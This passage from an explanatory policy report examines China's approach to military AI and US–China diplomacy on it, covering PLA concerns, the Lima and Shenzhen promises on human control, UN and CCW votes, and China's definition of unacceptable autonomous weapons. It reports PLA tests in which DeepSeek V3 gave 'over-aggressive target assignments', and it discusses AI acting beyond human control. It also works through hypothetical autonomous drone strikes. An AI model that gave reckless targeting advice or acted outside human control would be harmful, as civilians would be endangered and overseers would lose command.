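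The Party's desire to control the military could even lead it to favor autonomous weapons. Suppose the PLA sends a hundred drones over the Taiwan Strait and jamming cuts their link to headquarters. A junior officer on a nearby ship could choose their targets by short-range radio, but might hesitate, improvise or disobey. The drones' own software could instead choose targets using rules that headquarters wrote before launch, such as attacking only warships east of a certain line. Leaders who distrust their officers might prefer the software, provided it works as they expect.

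If an AI weapon doesn't follow orders, party leaders lose control more completely than they would to a disobedient officer, because they can't threaten or replace a drone in the middle of an attack. Their fear of losing command therefore gives them a strong reason to avoid unreliable AI, but only a weak reason to avoid reliable AI. This fear is probably strongest for nuclear weapons, where one unauthorized launch could end the party's rule.

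### What PLA writers worry about

PLA writers discuss several ways AI could fail them, and complain of too little data and inadequate algorithms. China last fought a major war in 1979, so it has to train its AI mostly on data from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. A program trained on peacetime photographs of American destroyers may not recognize one whose crew has switched off its lights and radar and changed its outline with netting.

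They also worry that commanders don't understand AI well enough to use it. Others fear that an enemy could exploit hidden weaknesses in the software, or that commanders could end up in "information cocoons", where they see only what a program selects for them.

According to the Jamestown Foundation, PLA researchers found that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles and that the more compact V3 sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments". The researchers also noted that tests had used small samples and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. Other analysts warned that AI decisions nobody can explain could weaken human oversight and make it hard to assign responsibility for deaths.

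These objections are serious and resemble those of American critics. Supporters of DeepSeek within the military answered with technical safeguards, including shared verification of the models, watermarks for tracing their outputs, and stricter logins. Watermarks and logins can help show who used a model and where an output came from, but they don't show whether the output is correct, for example whether a truck marked as a missile launcher was really an ambulance.

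Most of these worries are also about AI that doesn't work well enough yet, so more data, better models and better officer training would answer them and remove this reason for restraint. Chinese companies improve their models every few months, and V3 and R1 are already old.

Even AI that works perfectly could escalate a crisis. Yet Wang and colleagues found little discussion in the PLA literature of this risk or of AI acting beyond human control, though both topics are common in Western writing. The gap may reflect censorship, or the habits of journals that exist to promote modernization, and PLA officers may discuss the danger in private. Other Chinese analysts do write about escalation. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they expected the two leaders to consider communication channels that would keep military AI from escalating a crisis, according to *Could military AI use be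 on the agenda* (Wang, 2026).

The PLA's requests suggest how such a crisis might develop, even with a person in the loop on both sides. It wants systems that interpret world events from news, social media and commercial data, and Probasco and colleagues warn that this could make American signals harder to send. Suppose the United States moves an aircraft carrier towards Taiwan and tells Beijing privately that it will stop short of the strait. The software tracks the carrier but doesn't have the private message, so it reports a likely attack. If Chinese commanders then disperse their missiles, American satellites will detect the movement, and American software may also report a likely attack.

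### Taiwan, the purges and the lack of scrutiny

The strongest pressure against caution comes from China's military goals for Taiwan. The Department of War reports that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over the island by the end of 2027. This is an American reading, and being able to fight a war is different from planning to start one. But the goal sets a deadline about a year away, which leaves officers with less patience for long tests.

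AI would also be especially useful to the PLA in a war over Taiwan. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could sink an invasion fleet, so any program that finds them would be valuable. The many requests for underwater sensing are consistent with this need. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A Washington consultancy estimates that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

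The second pressure is distrust of human commanders. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. American advocates usually argue that these systems help good officers work faster. But if the aim is to correct bad officers, a rule that lets them overrule the software defeats part of the purpose.

The requests in their study date from 2023 and 2024, before the purges emptied most of the Central Military Commission. The Pentagon's latest report lists widespread removals of generals and admirals, including some that were not previously public, according to *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025). By April 2026 the campaign had also reached operational commanders, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A leader who has removed this many senior officers may want software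 that headquarters controls to make more of the decisions. The replacements will often have less experience and so be less able to tell when the software is wrong.

Tang thinks the purges may help Xi carry out the new plan, because officers have seen what happens to those who only pretend to comply. But fear could also keep officers from reporting problems. If an AI system favored by the leadership fails half its trials, the officer who finds out may be safest saying nothing. Xi could then believe that the army's AI is much better than it is, and take risks based on that belief.

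In the United States, auditors, reporters and senators sometimes expose such problems. China has no free press to publish leaks and no independent legislature to hold hearings. When Reuters asked the defense ministry, DeepSeek and Norinco about military AI, none replied. Reporters and foreign researchers have had to piece together the PLA's plans from patents and procurement records.

### No published counterpart to Directive 3000.09

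China does not appear to have published any rule like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. No public Chinese document specifies which officials must approve such a weapon, what tests it must pass, or how much human judgment its design must allow. Part Fifteen of the five-year plan promises more effective military regulations and stricter enforcement, but does not mention human control of weapons.

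The PLA may have internal rules that it keeps secret. It regulates many other things in detail. For example, regulations that took effect in March 2026 set standards for judging how much a military theory adds to combat power. China also belongs to a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires members to check whether each new weapon is lawful. Members don't have to publish these reviews, so outsiders can't tell how China conducts them. The United States never ratified the treaty, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons anyway.

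China's defense leaders have publicly promised that humans will keep control of weapons, and its diplomats have made proposals on the subject at the UN. The promise presumably binds the PLA, but only for as long as those leaders stand by it. It does not say how much human control is enough, and only people in the party and the army could check whether it is being kept. If the Pentagon is right that most of China's uncrewed systems still need an operator, the promise limits the PLA little at present. It will become a serious constraint when the PLA has drones that can hunt ships under jamming, and China has not fought a war that would test it.

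A secret rule might still make Chinese weapons safer, but it can't reassure American planners, who will probably assume the worst. China could publish at least a general approval process and reveal few military secrets. The United States has published its own since 2012 without disclosing how any particular weapon works.

### What Chinese people think

Little is known about what people in China think of military AI, and it would be hard to find out. Foreign organizations need official approval to run surveys there. Online polls miss many older and rural people. The army is a sensitive subject, and someone who dislikes armed robots may tell an interviewer the opposite to be safe.

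Researchers can partly avoid the last problem with a method called a list experiment. Suppose they show 1,000 people four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with, not which ones. Another 1,000 people see the same four and a fifth: "The army should never let a machine choose whom to kill." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40 percent agree with the fifth, although nobody has had to admit it. But the margin of error is large. With groups of this size and a typical spread of answers, the real figure could be anywhere from about 31 to 49 percent. Asking all 2,000 people directly would narrow the range to about two points either way, but some would lie.

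Even honest answers to a poll would depend on what people have been able to read. According to Wang and colleagues, state news outlets such as Xinhua republish many of the PLA Daily articles on AI and kill chains, so civilians see the army's hopes for the technology. The engineers' doubts appear mainly in specialist journals. A poll might therefore find strong support for military AI among people who had never seen an argument against it.

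The party probably knows more about public opinion than any outside pollster. Probasco and colleagues found several PLA requests for software that would analyze sentiment across the whole internet to help the authorities respond to emergencies. Chinese citizens can't vote a leader out over military AI, but leaders who fear unrest can't entirely ignore public anger. They might tighten the rules if an autonomous drone crashed into a Chinese apartment block, but probably not if one killed foreign civilians, since state media could choose not to report it.

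## What American and Chinese leaders have agreed with each other

China has published no rule on autonomous weapons, so American planners have to judge its intentions partly by what Xi promises American presidents. Of the five most relevant meetings since May 2024, only two produced a promise about what armed forces may do with AI.

| Meeting | Result for AI | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks | Each government, separately |
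| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Plan for an official dialogue | China, while American officials only spoke about it |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in almost the same words |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Apparently neither government. The US treasury secretary described it on television |

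### Geneva and Lima

The first talks, which followed from a summit between Biden and Xi in San Francisco, took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and set no limits. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes "in-depth, professional, and constructive exchanges" about the risks of AI and how to govern it. McGuire, who led American policy on these talks, says the United States sent technical experts to explain which dangers the two countries shared, while China sent diplomats who complained about American controls on chips. McGuire wants tighter controls and is hardly neutral, but both accounts could be true.

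In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in Fudan University's wording. This remains the clearest promise about military AI that the two countries have made to each other, and a bill on nuclear launch now before Congress would make the American commitment law. The promise covers only the decision itself, so a president who launched nuclear weapons because of a false warning from software would not have broken it. Neither country gave up anything it was known to want by making the promise.

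Trump returned to office two months later. The two governments never scheduled a second round of the Geneva talks.

### "Standard guardrails"

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The American company Anthropic had recently given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities worried officials in both countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had become the main American voice on AI talks with China, told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He promised a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

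Trump was vaguer. "We talked about possibly working together for guardrails," he told reporters on the flight home, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*. When they asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time."

China's Foreign Ministry said on 19 May that the two leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". In the week after the summit, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* noted that the United States had issued no similar statement. The two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole also differed. Liu's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine.

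Bessent's protocol concerned terrorists and criminals. Fudan University points out that this gave the two governments a shared threat to discuss and moved the talks away from their own military competition. It is a sensible subject, and an easy one because neither army would have to change anything.

Each side also suggested that the other needed the talks more. Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

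### The September dialogue and incident channel

Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September produced something closer to a common text. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls on int'l* (2026) quotes the passage on AI from the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

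Trump calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the new term, but *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, has nearly the same sentences as the American text with "AI" in place of "SI".

The two governments agreed to talk, in almost identical words, and neither version mentions weapons. Xi sounded keener on restraint than Trump. According to China's account, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Trump is resisting curbs.

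Bessent had pushed for the incident channel in meetings before the summit, and some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. An AI agent that broke into a power company would presumably qualify. A navy drone that sank a patrol boat by mistake might qualify too, or the two militaries might insist on handling it themselves.

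For that second case, a military agreement mentioned below the eight points on Xinhua's list could matter more than the channel. The American and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible. The memorandum would involve the people who operate the weapons, though Xinhua's line about it doesn't mention AI.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

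Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had reached an agreement on military AI and called it "very important". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, gives his words. He described the agreement in three ways, and they don't mean the same thing:

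- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither country should launch a "major military operation" unless a human is involved.

The first version covers every military decision, however small, and has the software making the decision with a human somehow involved. The second covers only major actions but seems to require more, since it rules out autonomy during the action. The third is the weakest because it applies only to the launch, which a person has ordered in practically every military operation in history.

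Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so his words should not be read like the text of a treaty. But there is no treaty or joint statement, and the White House does not appear to have published an account of the agreement.

By contrast, the Chinese account of Xi's remarks on AI does not mention armed forces. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". A longer Chinese-language report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), includes the same sentence from Xi and says Trump proposed more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence, in that order.

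Xi's sentence is broader than Bessent's because it covers all AI, civilian and military. Xi was proposing what China and the United States "should" do, while Bessent described an agreement already made.

The gap has several possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to the military point in private and preferred not to publish it, perhaps because it concerns the PLA. Bessent may have taken Xi's general phrase and applied it to weapons himself. Or Trump may have raised the point and mistaken a polite reply for agreement. The Chinese reports leave out much of the conversation (Yang and Wang mention an exchange of views on international issues without describing it), so the omission doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. But if a Chinese official wanted to deny the agreement next year, no Chinese text would contradict the denial.

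### A missile defense, a swarm and a list

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Its effect depends almost entirely on what "major" and "involved" mean, and three cases show how widely their meanings can vary.

Suppose a destroyer's radar detects ten missiles 27 kilometers away, each flying at 900 meters a second. They will arrive in thirty seconds, which gives an operator three seconds per missile. The captain switched the ship's defenses to automatic an hour ago, so the software fires without human approval. If "involved" means approving each shot, the captain broke the agreement by letting the software save the ship, and no navy would accept such a rule. If switching on the system an hour earlier is enough, the captain kept the agreement, but a commander who switches on an attacking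 weapon and leaves it unsupervised could make the same argument.

The governments could avoid this problem by deciding that defense is never "major". But that would also exempt an air-defense battery that mistook an airliner for a bomber. It would even exempt one that correctly identified a Chinese or American bomber and shot it down during a crisis, which is among the single actions most likely to start a war.

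In the second case, an admiral sends a hundred drones into the Taiwan Strait to attack warships. Jamming then cuts the radio link, and the drones choose their own targets. Bessent's third version permits this, because a human launched the operation. His second version seems to forbid it, since an attack on a fleet is surely major and the drones are acting alone. A government could get around the second version too by counting each strike separately. One drone hitting a patrol boat with twelve people aboard may not be a major military action, but a hundred such strikes would endanger 1,200 people.

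The definitions matter most in this case. Both militaries have strong reasons to want weapons that keep working under jamming near Taiwan, and a promise to forgo them would be a serious sacrifice.

In the third case, software produces a list of 300 buildings to bomb, and an officer approves every one between midnight and five in the morning, which allows one minute per building with no breaks. All three versions permit this because the operation is major, a human is involved in every decision, and no weapon acts alone. Yet the officer may have done little more than read the addresses. To rule this out, the agreement would need to specify what involvement requires, such as seeing the evidence for each target and having enough time to question it.

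The agreement, under its loosest reading, forbids a computer from starting a large attack that no human ordered, and neither government has said it wants such attacks. Under the strictest reading, it would ban automatic ship defenses and many of the drones the Pentagon wants for Taiwan. The United States could meet the loose version without changing Directive 3000.09, which already sets a stricter standard. China could probably meet it without changing anything.

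### First step or free words

On a hopeful reading, these agreements are a first step. The US–Soviet hotline of 1963 removed no missiles, but more demanding agreements followed it. American and Chinese leaders have also widened the subject, from nuclear weapons in 2024 to "major military actions" in 2026, if Bessent's account is right. A real agreement on conventional attacks would be evidence against McGuire's view that the two countries would give up military AI only in nuclear launch decisions.

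China also has a selfish reason to take part, which is more reassuring than goodwill. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Beijing first suspected that Mythos was American hype, or an excuse to deny China access. It then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing "a real incentive" to support rules on misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication. But Lee also expects China to speed up its use of AI agents, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

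Sceptics can answer that even in the assurance game described earlier, where each side only needs to believe the other, a promise of restraint doesn't help a state tell whether its rival is honest. A rival that has already decided to race also does better if the other side limits its military AI, so it gains by promising restraint just as an honest one does. The promise would help only if making it hurt a state that meant to race.

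Neither country visibly gave anything up in the Shenzhen agreement. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He meant to reassure people that rivalry wouldn't spoil the deal, but a limit that didn't affect military competition would do little to restrain military AI.

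For now, the sceptics have the stronger case. The hotline was also only a way to talk, but the two governments signed an agreement to create it. By contrast, two weeks after Shenzhen, the only evidence of the military promise was one American official's description. That could change quickly, even without a treaty.

### What would turn it into a limit

The easiest step would be to agree on common definitions. The two governments could publish one page on what counts as a major action and what a human must do to be involved, perhaps using cases like the three above. They have not visibly begun, and after September they couldn't even be seen to use the same name for the technology.

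The two militaries would have to talk next, because the officials who have handled AI so far don't command any weapons. Bessent runs the Treasury. China sent diplomats to Geneva, and the four Chinese officials Yang and Wang name as present in Shenzhen are all civilians, though others attended. A promise by the Foreign Ministry would not bind the PLA. The September plan for a crisis memorandum is the closest the two governments have come to starting military talks. China's two reports on Shenzhen mention neither the memorandum nor the exchange on AI that was due that month.

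A hotline helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defense minister had declined a call from the American defense secretary. If an American drone sank a Chinese coast guard ship at night because its software mistook the ship for a missile boat, the American officer on duty would have perhaps twenty minutes to reach someone who could hold back a Chinese response, explain that the software had failed, and show that the other drones were turning around. The two sides would need to have agreed beforehand on who answers, in which language, and what counts as proof, and to have practiced the procedure. The two governments have agreed to create the incident channel, but neither has announced a test.

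Advance notice of exercises would address a different danger, that one side mistakes the other's rehearsal for an attack. If the PLA planned to fly 200 drones near Taiwan, all controlled by one program, it could tell the Pentagon the date and area beforehand. The two militaries could build on a voluntary arrangement they signed in 2014 to notify each other of major military activities. Neither government's list from September includes advance notice of exercises that use AI.

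None of these steps would require either army to give up a weapon, and only the definitions would restrict how it fights. The steps are therefore a fair test of whether each government intends to limit military AI, since one that won't define "involved" is unlikely to accept inspections.

Disagreement over chips may hinder the AI dialogue. Fudan University calls chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the dialogue, whereas McGuire wants Washington to refuse to discuss them there. If the two governments take these positions, the talks could stall before they reach weapons, much as McGuire says they did in Geneva.

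### Five questions for Lima and Shenzhen

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Both governments, by their word alone | Both leaders, according to Bessent, though China has published only Xi's general remark |
| What is forbidden? | Giving a machine the decision to use nuclear weapons | At the least, launching a major operation with no human involved |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody |
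| What does it cost? | Nothing that either country was known to want | Nothing yet. It would cost a lot if humans had to approve each attack |
| Did it hold under pressure? | No nuclear crisis between the two countries has tested it | It is too new to tell |

The Lima and Shenzhen promises are both easy to keep, but for different reasons. A country that broke the Lima promise would mainly endanger itself, as in game 3. Nobody has defined the Shenzhen promise, so keeping it requires little of either country. Any definition strict enough to stop the swarm in the strait would give each military a reason to cheat, and neither could easily tell whether the other was cheating.

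Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the point in writing. They also have a tariff truce to settle there, and Bessent says he is approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

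## How the two governments have voted and signed on military AI

Washington and Beijing have also taken recorded positions on military AI in multilateral forums. None of the texts in the table below is legally binding. The REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, end with a statement on responsible military AI that governments may endorse. The US State Department wrote the Political Declaration and invited other states to join. UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations passed by majority vote.

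| Date | Text | United States | China | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed | About 60 states |
| 2023 | Political Declaration | Issued it | Did not endorse | 58 states |
| December 2023 | Resolution on autonomous weapons | In favor | Abstained | 152–4–11 |
| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse | About 60 states |
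| December 2024 | Resolution on autonomous weapons | In favor | Not against | 166–3–15 |
| December 2024 | Resolution on military AI | In favor | Not against | 159–2–5 |
| December 2025 | Resolution on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained | 164–6–7 |
| December 2025 | Resolution on military AI | Against | In favor or absent | 167–5–5 |
| December 2025 | Resolution on AI in nuclear command | Against | Not against | 118–9–44 |
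| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 35 of 85 states |

The totals for resolutions are votes for, against and abstaining in the full Assembly. The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), which lists the states that voted no but not always those that abstained. "Not against" therefore means only that China did not vote no.

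The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each draft some weeks before the full Assembly does. In its latest vote on autonomous weapons, in October 2026, 163 states voted in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has stayed close to 160 states over four years of committee votes, at 164, 161, 156 and 163.

### Washington's reversal

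The United States voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI under Biden and against them under Trump. The wording explains only part of the change. A government opposed to a treaty could reasonably reject the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, in which the Assembly asked the CCW's members to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". But the resolution on military AI only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes that resolution and the one on nuclear command as efforts to understand the consequences of using AI for military purposes.

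A better explanation is that the Trump administration objects to international bodies dealing with AI at all. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by such bodies to govern AI centrally. Five months later the United States declined to endorse the REAIM declaration in A Coruña, though it had endorsed the previous two.

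The US vote against the resolution on nuclear command looks the strangest, because Biden and Xi had agreed a year earlier that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly went further and demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems". That covers every sensor and radio link that informs the decision, including those that already use AI. Britain, France and Russia also voted no, which left China as the only one of the five long-established nuclear powers that did not.

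The United States has not reversed its position on a binding treaty. *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (Human Rights Watch, 2024), published in Biden's last weeks in office, already lists it with India, Israel and Russia among the powers that had exploited the CCW's rules to prevent progress. Biden's government preferred its own voluntary standards. The Political Declaration asks states to test military AI, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It bans no weapon and has no inspectors, and it required little change at the Pentagon because Directive 3000.09 already required much the same for autonomous weapons.

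### What China signs

China endorsed the general call to action in The Hague but did not endorse the more detailed blueprint in Seoul. Part of the blueprint called for humans to keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Xi accepted a narrower version of this from Biden two months later, so China probably did not object to human control itself. It may have disliked the broad wording, or preferred to make such a promise directly to Washington and get credit for it.

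By 2026, many governments besides the United States and China had also become reluctant to sign. Fifty of the 85 governments in A Coruña did not endorse the declaration. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described their position as a prisoner's dilemma.

### How one state can stop 127

The CCW is a framework convention, with general rules in its main text and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that chose to accept it. But the 128 members need consensus even to start negotiating one, so a single objection can block the negotiations. In the General Assembly, which does not require consensus, the United States lost by 164 votes to 6.

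A government would likely block a treaty it could simply refuse to join partly because treaties also affect countries outside them. If America's allies banned drones that hunt people, they might refuse to let US forces launch such drones from their territory, and American officers would have to explain why they used a weapon that most of the world had outlawed. Blocking the talks avoids both problems, which suggests that the objecting governments expect a treaty to have some effect.

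The talks began with informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, after which the members set up an expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group is open to all members, so any of them can block its reports too. In 2023 the members gave it three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could be a treaty or a nonbinding statement, and the group would list what it might contain but not draft the text.

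The group met for 30 days over those three years. Before the last session Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", as WILPF, a women's peace organization, reported. On the final day, 4 September 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia still left diplomats doubtful of a result, wrote Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The group did adopt a report that day. A machine-made transcript of a meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records how its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized the contents:

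- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- a statement that the law of war applies to such weapons
- a requirement of human judgment and control
- steps to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, so that users can understand its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

In den Bosch called this a "monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Both descriptions seem fair. For the first time, all the military powers in the CCW had accepted an outline of what rules might cover, partly because it committed them to nothing.

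### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's review conference in Geneva, which meets about every five years, would make the next decision. On 22 October, a coalition of 50 states asked for a strict mandate. Under the Irish-led plan, an expert group would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports these details, citing the Guardian.

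The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal then shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and the outcome it describes matches other reports.

- *Early in the week.* A clear majority backs a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
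- *Thursday evening.* Every important part of the plan is in square brackets, the diplomatic sign for disputed text.
- *Friday afternoon.* A new draft proposes a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law. Hardly anyone knows what a framework protocol would be.
- *Saturday, about 2:00.* The draft is now to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promises a treaty.
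- *Saturday, 3:30.* "Elaborate" has replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions are gone.

The members accepted that last version shortly before dawn. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and the members will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Any state can therefore block the text during drafting, or later stop it from becoming binding.

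Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The wording shows a little progress, since the group now has to write an instrument rather than only collect elements for one. But states that want a treaty have lost at least two more years, and armies are buying the weapons in the meantime.

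Russia did most of the visible blocking on the last night. Its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States favored voluntary norms, and *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) cites a Swissinfo report that names the country among the opponents of a treaty mandate. Because Russia refused first, nobody found out whether the United States would have vetoed the final drafts alone.

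China had even less need to reveal its position. In September its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and hoped for a mandate acceptable to all. None of these accounts of the November conference blames China for the result. China may have been willing to accept a treaty, but it is equally possible that it was content to let Russia object.

The treaty's supporters can now leave the CCW, as the campaigners against landmines did, and Løvold thinks serious states will have to. They could adopt a strict text by majority vote in another forum, but the United States, China and Russia would probably not sign it, so the treaty would not bind the states building most of the weapons.

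### China's five conditions

China says it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons. In 2018 its diplomats told the expert group that they favored banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a 2022 paper they said states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The paper lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, and the natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to qualify.

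An army could release a small drone over a town to attack anyone carrying a rifle. If jamming cut the drone's radio link, nobody could call it back.

| Characteristic | What it means | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Yes, unless choosing the town counts as control |
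| No termination | No way to stop the weapon once it has started | Yes, while the jamming lasts |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills whatever the conditions, the setting or the target | No, because it looks for rifles |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and develops abilities beyond what people expected | No, because engineers fixed its software before launch |

The drone has three of the five characteristics, so China's ban would not cover it, even if it mistook a farmer's hoe for a rifle. If the army removed the rifle test and let the drone attack every person it saw, it would have four, and the ban still would not apply. To have all five, it would also need to be able to rewrite its own behavior in flight. Even then, engineers could exempt it by adding a timer that made it land after an hour, because the ban covers only weapons that cannot be stopped.

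Probably no army would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because a machine that kills at random, can't be stopped and changes in unexpected ways might kill the army's own troops. The law of war also already bans indiscriminate weapons.

China's definition of an acceptable weapon is much more demanding. The weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must comply with the law of war, and humans must always control it and be able to suspend it at any time. The jammed drone does not meet this definition, so it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. The same is true of many drones that an army would want in the Taiwan Strait. China has proposed to prohibit only unacceptable weapons. If it agreed to ban every weapon that was not acceptable, it would give up valuable drones.

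Chinese diplomats defend the narrow definition by arguing that states can't negotiate a ban until they agree on what it covers, and that a loose definition might include air defenses and other automated weapons that armies have used for decades. The diplomats also worry that broad rules would hold back civilian AI, which uses much of the same technology. The concern about definitions is serious, since the Pentagon has had trouble with its own. A narrow ban that every major power accepted might also be a basis for wider ones.

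Critics answer that the definition lets China appear to support a ban without giving anything up. In 2018 the analyst Elsa Kania described China's position as "strategic ambiguity" and noted that its air force was promoting research on autonomous drone swarms at the same time. The details favor the critics, because a government that only wanted to protect air defenses could exempt weapons that shoot at incoming missiles, without limiting the ban to weapons that also learn by themselves.

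### The American case for existing law

The US government holds that states don't need a new treaty because the law of war already governs every weapon, whatever its software. Three of that law's rules matter most. An attacker must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians. The civilian harm the attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take precautions, including calling off an attack once it becomes clear that it would break either of the other rules.

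Even without a treaty on autonomous weapons, these rules apply to the Navy's hypothetical drone from earlier, which searches a coast for missile launchers for up to two hours under jamming. If the drone can't tell launchers from crane trucks, sending it to a busy port breaks the rule of distinction. If a clinic stands beside a known launcher, the commander has to weigh the risk to the clinic before launching the drone.

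Suppose the coast road is empty at launch, but 70 minutes later two buses of refugees stop next to a launcher. A pilot who saw them would have to reconsider. The drone strikes because nobody is watching and its software doesn't recognize the buses as a reason to wait. The commander weighed the harm honestly at the start, and the duty to call off the attack never took effect because the danger never became clear to any person.

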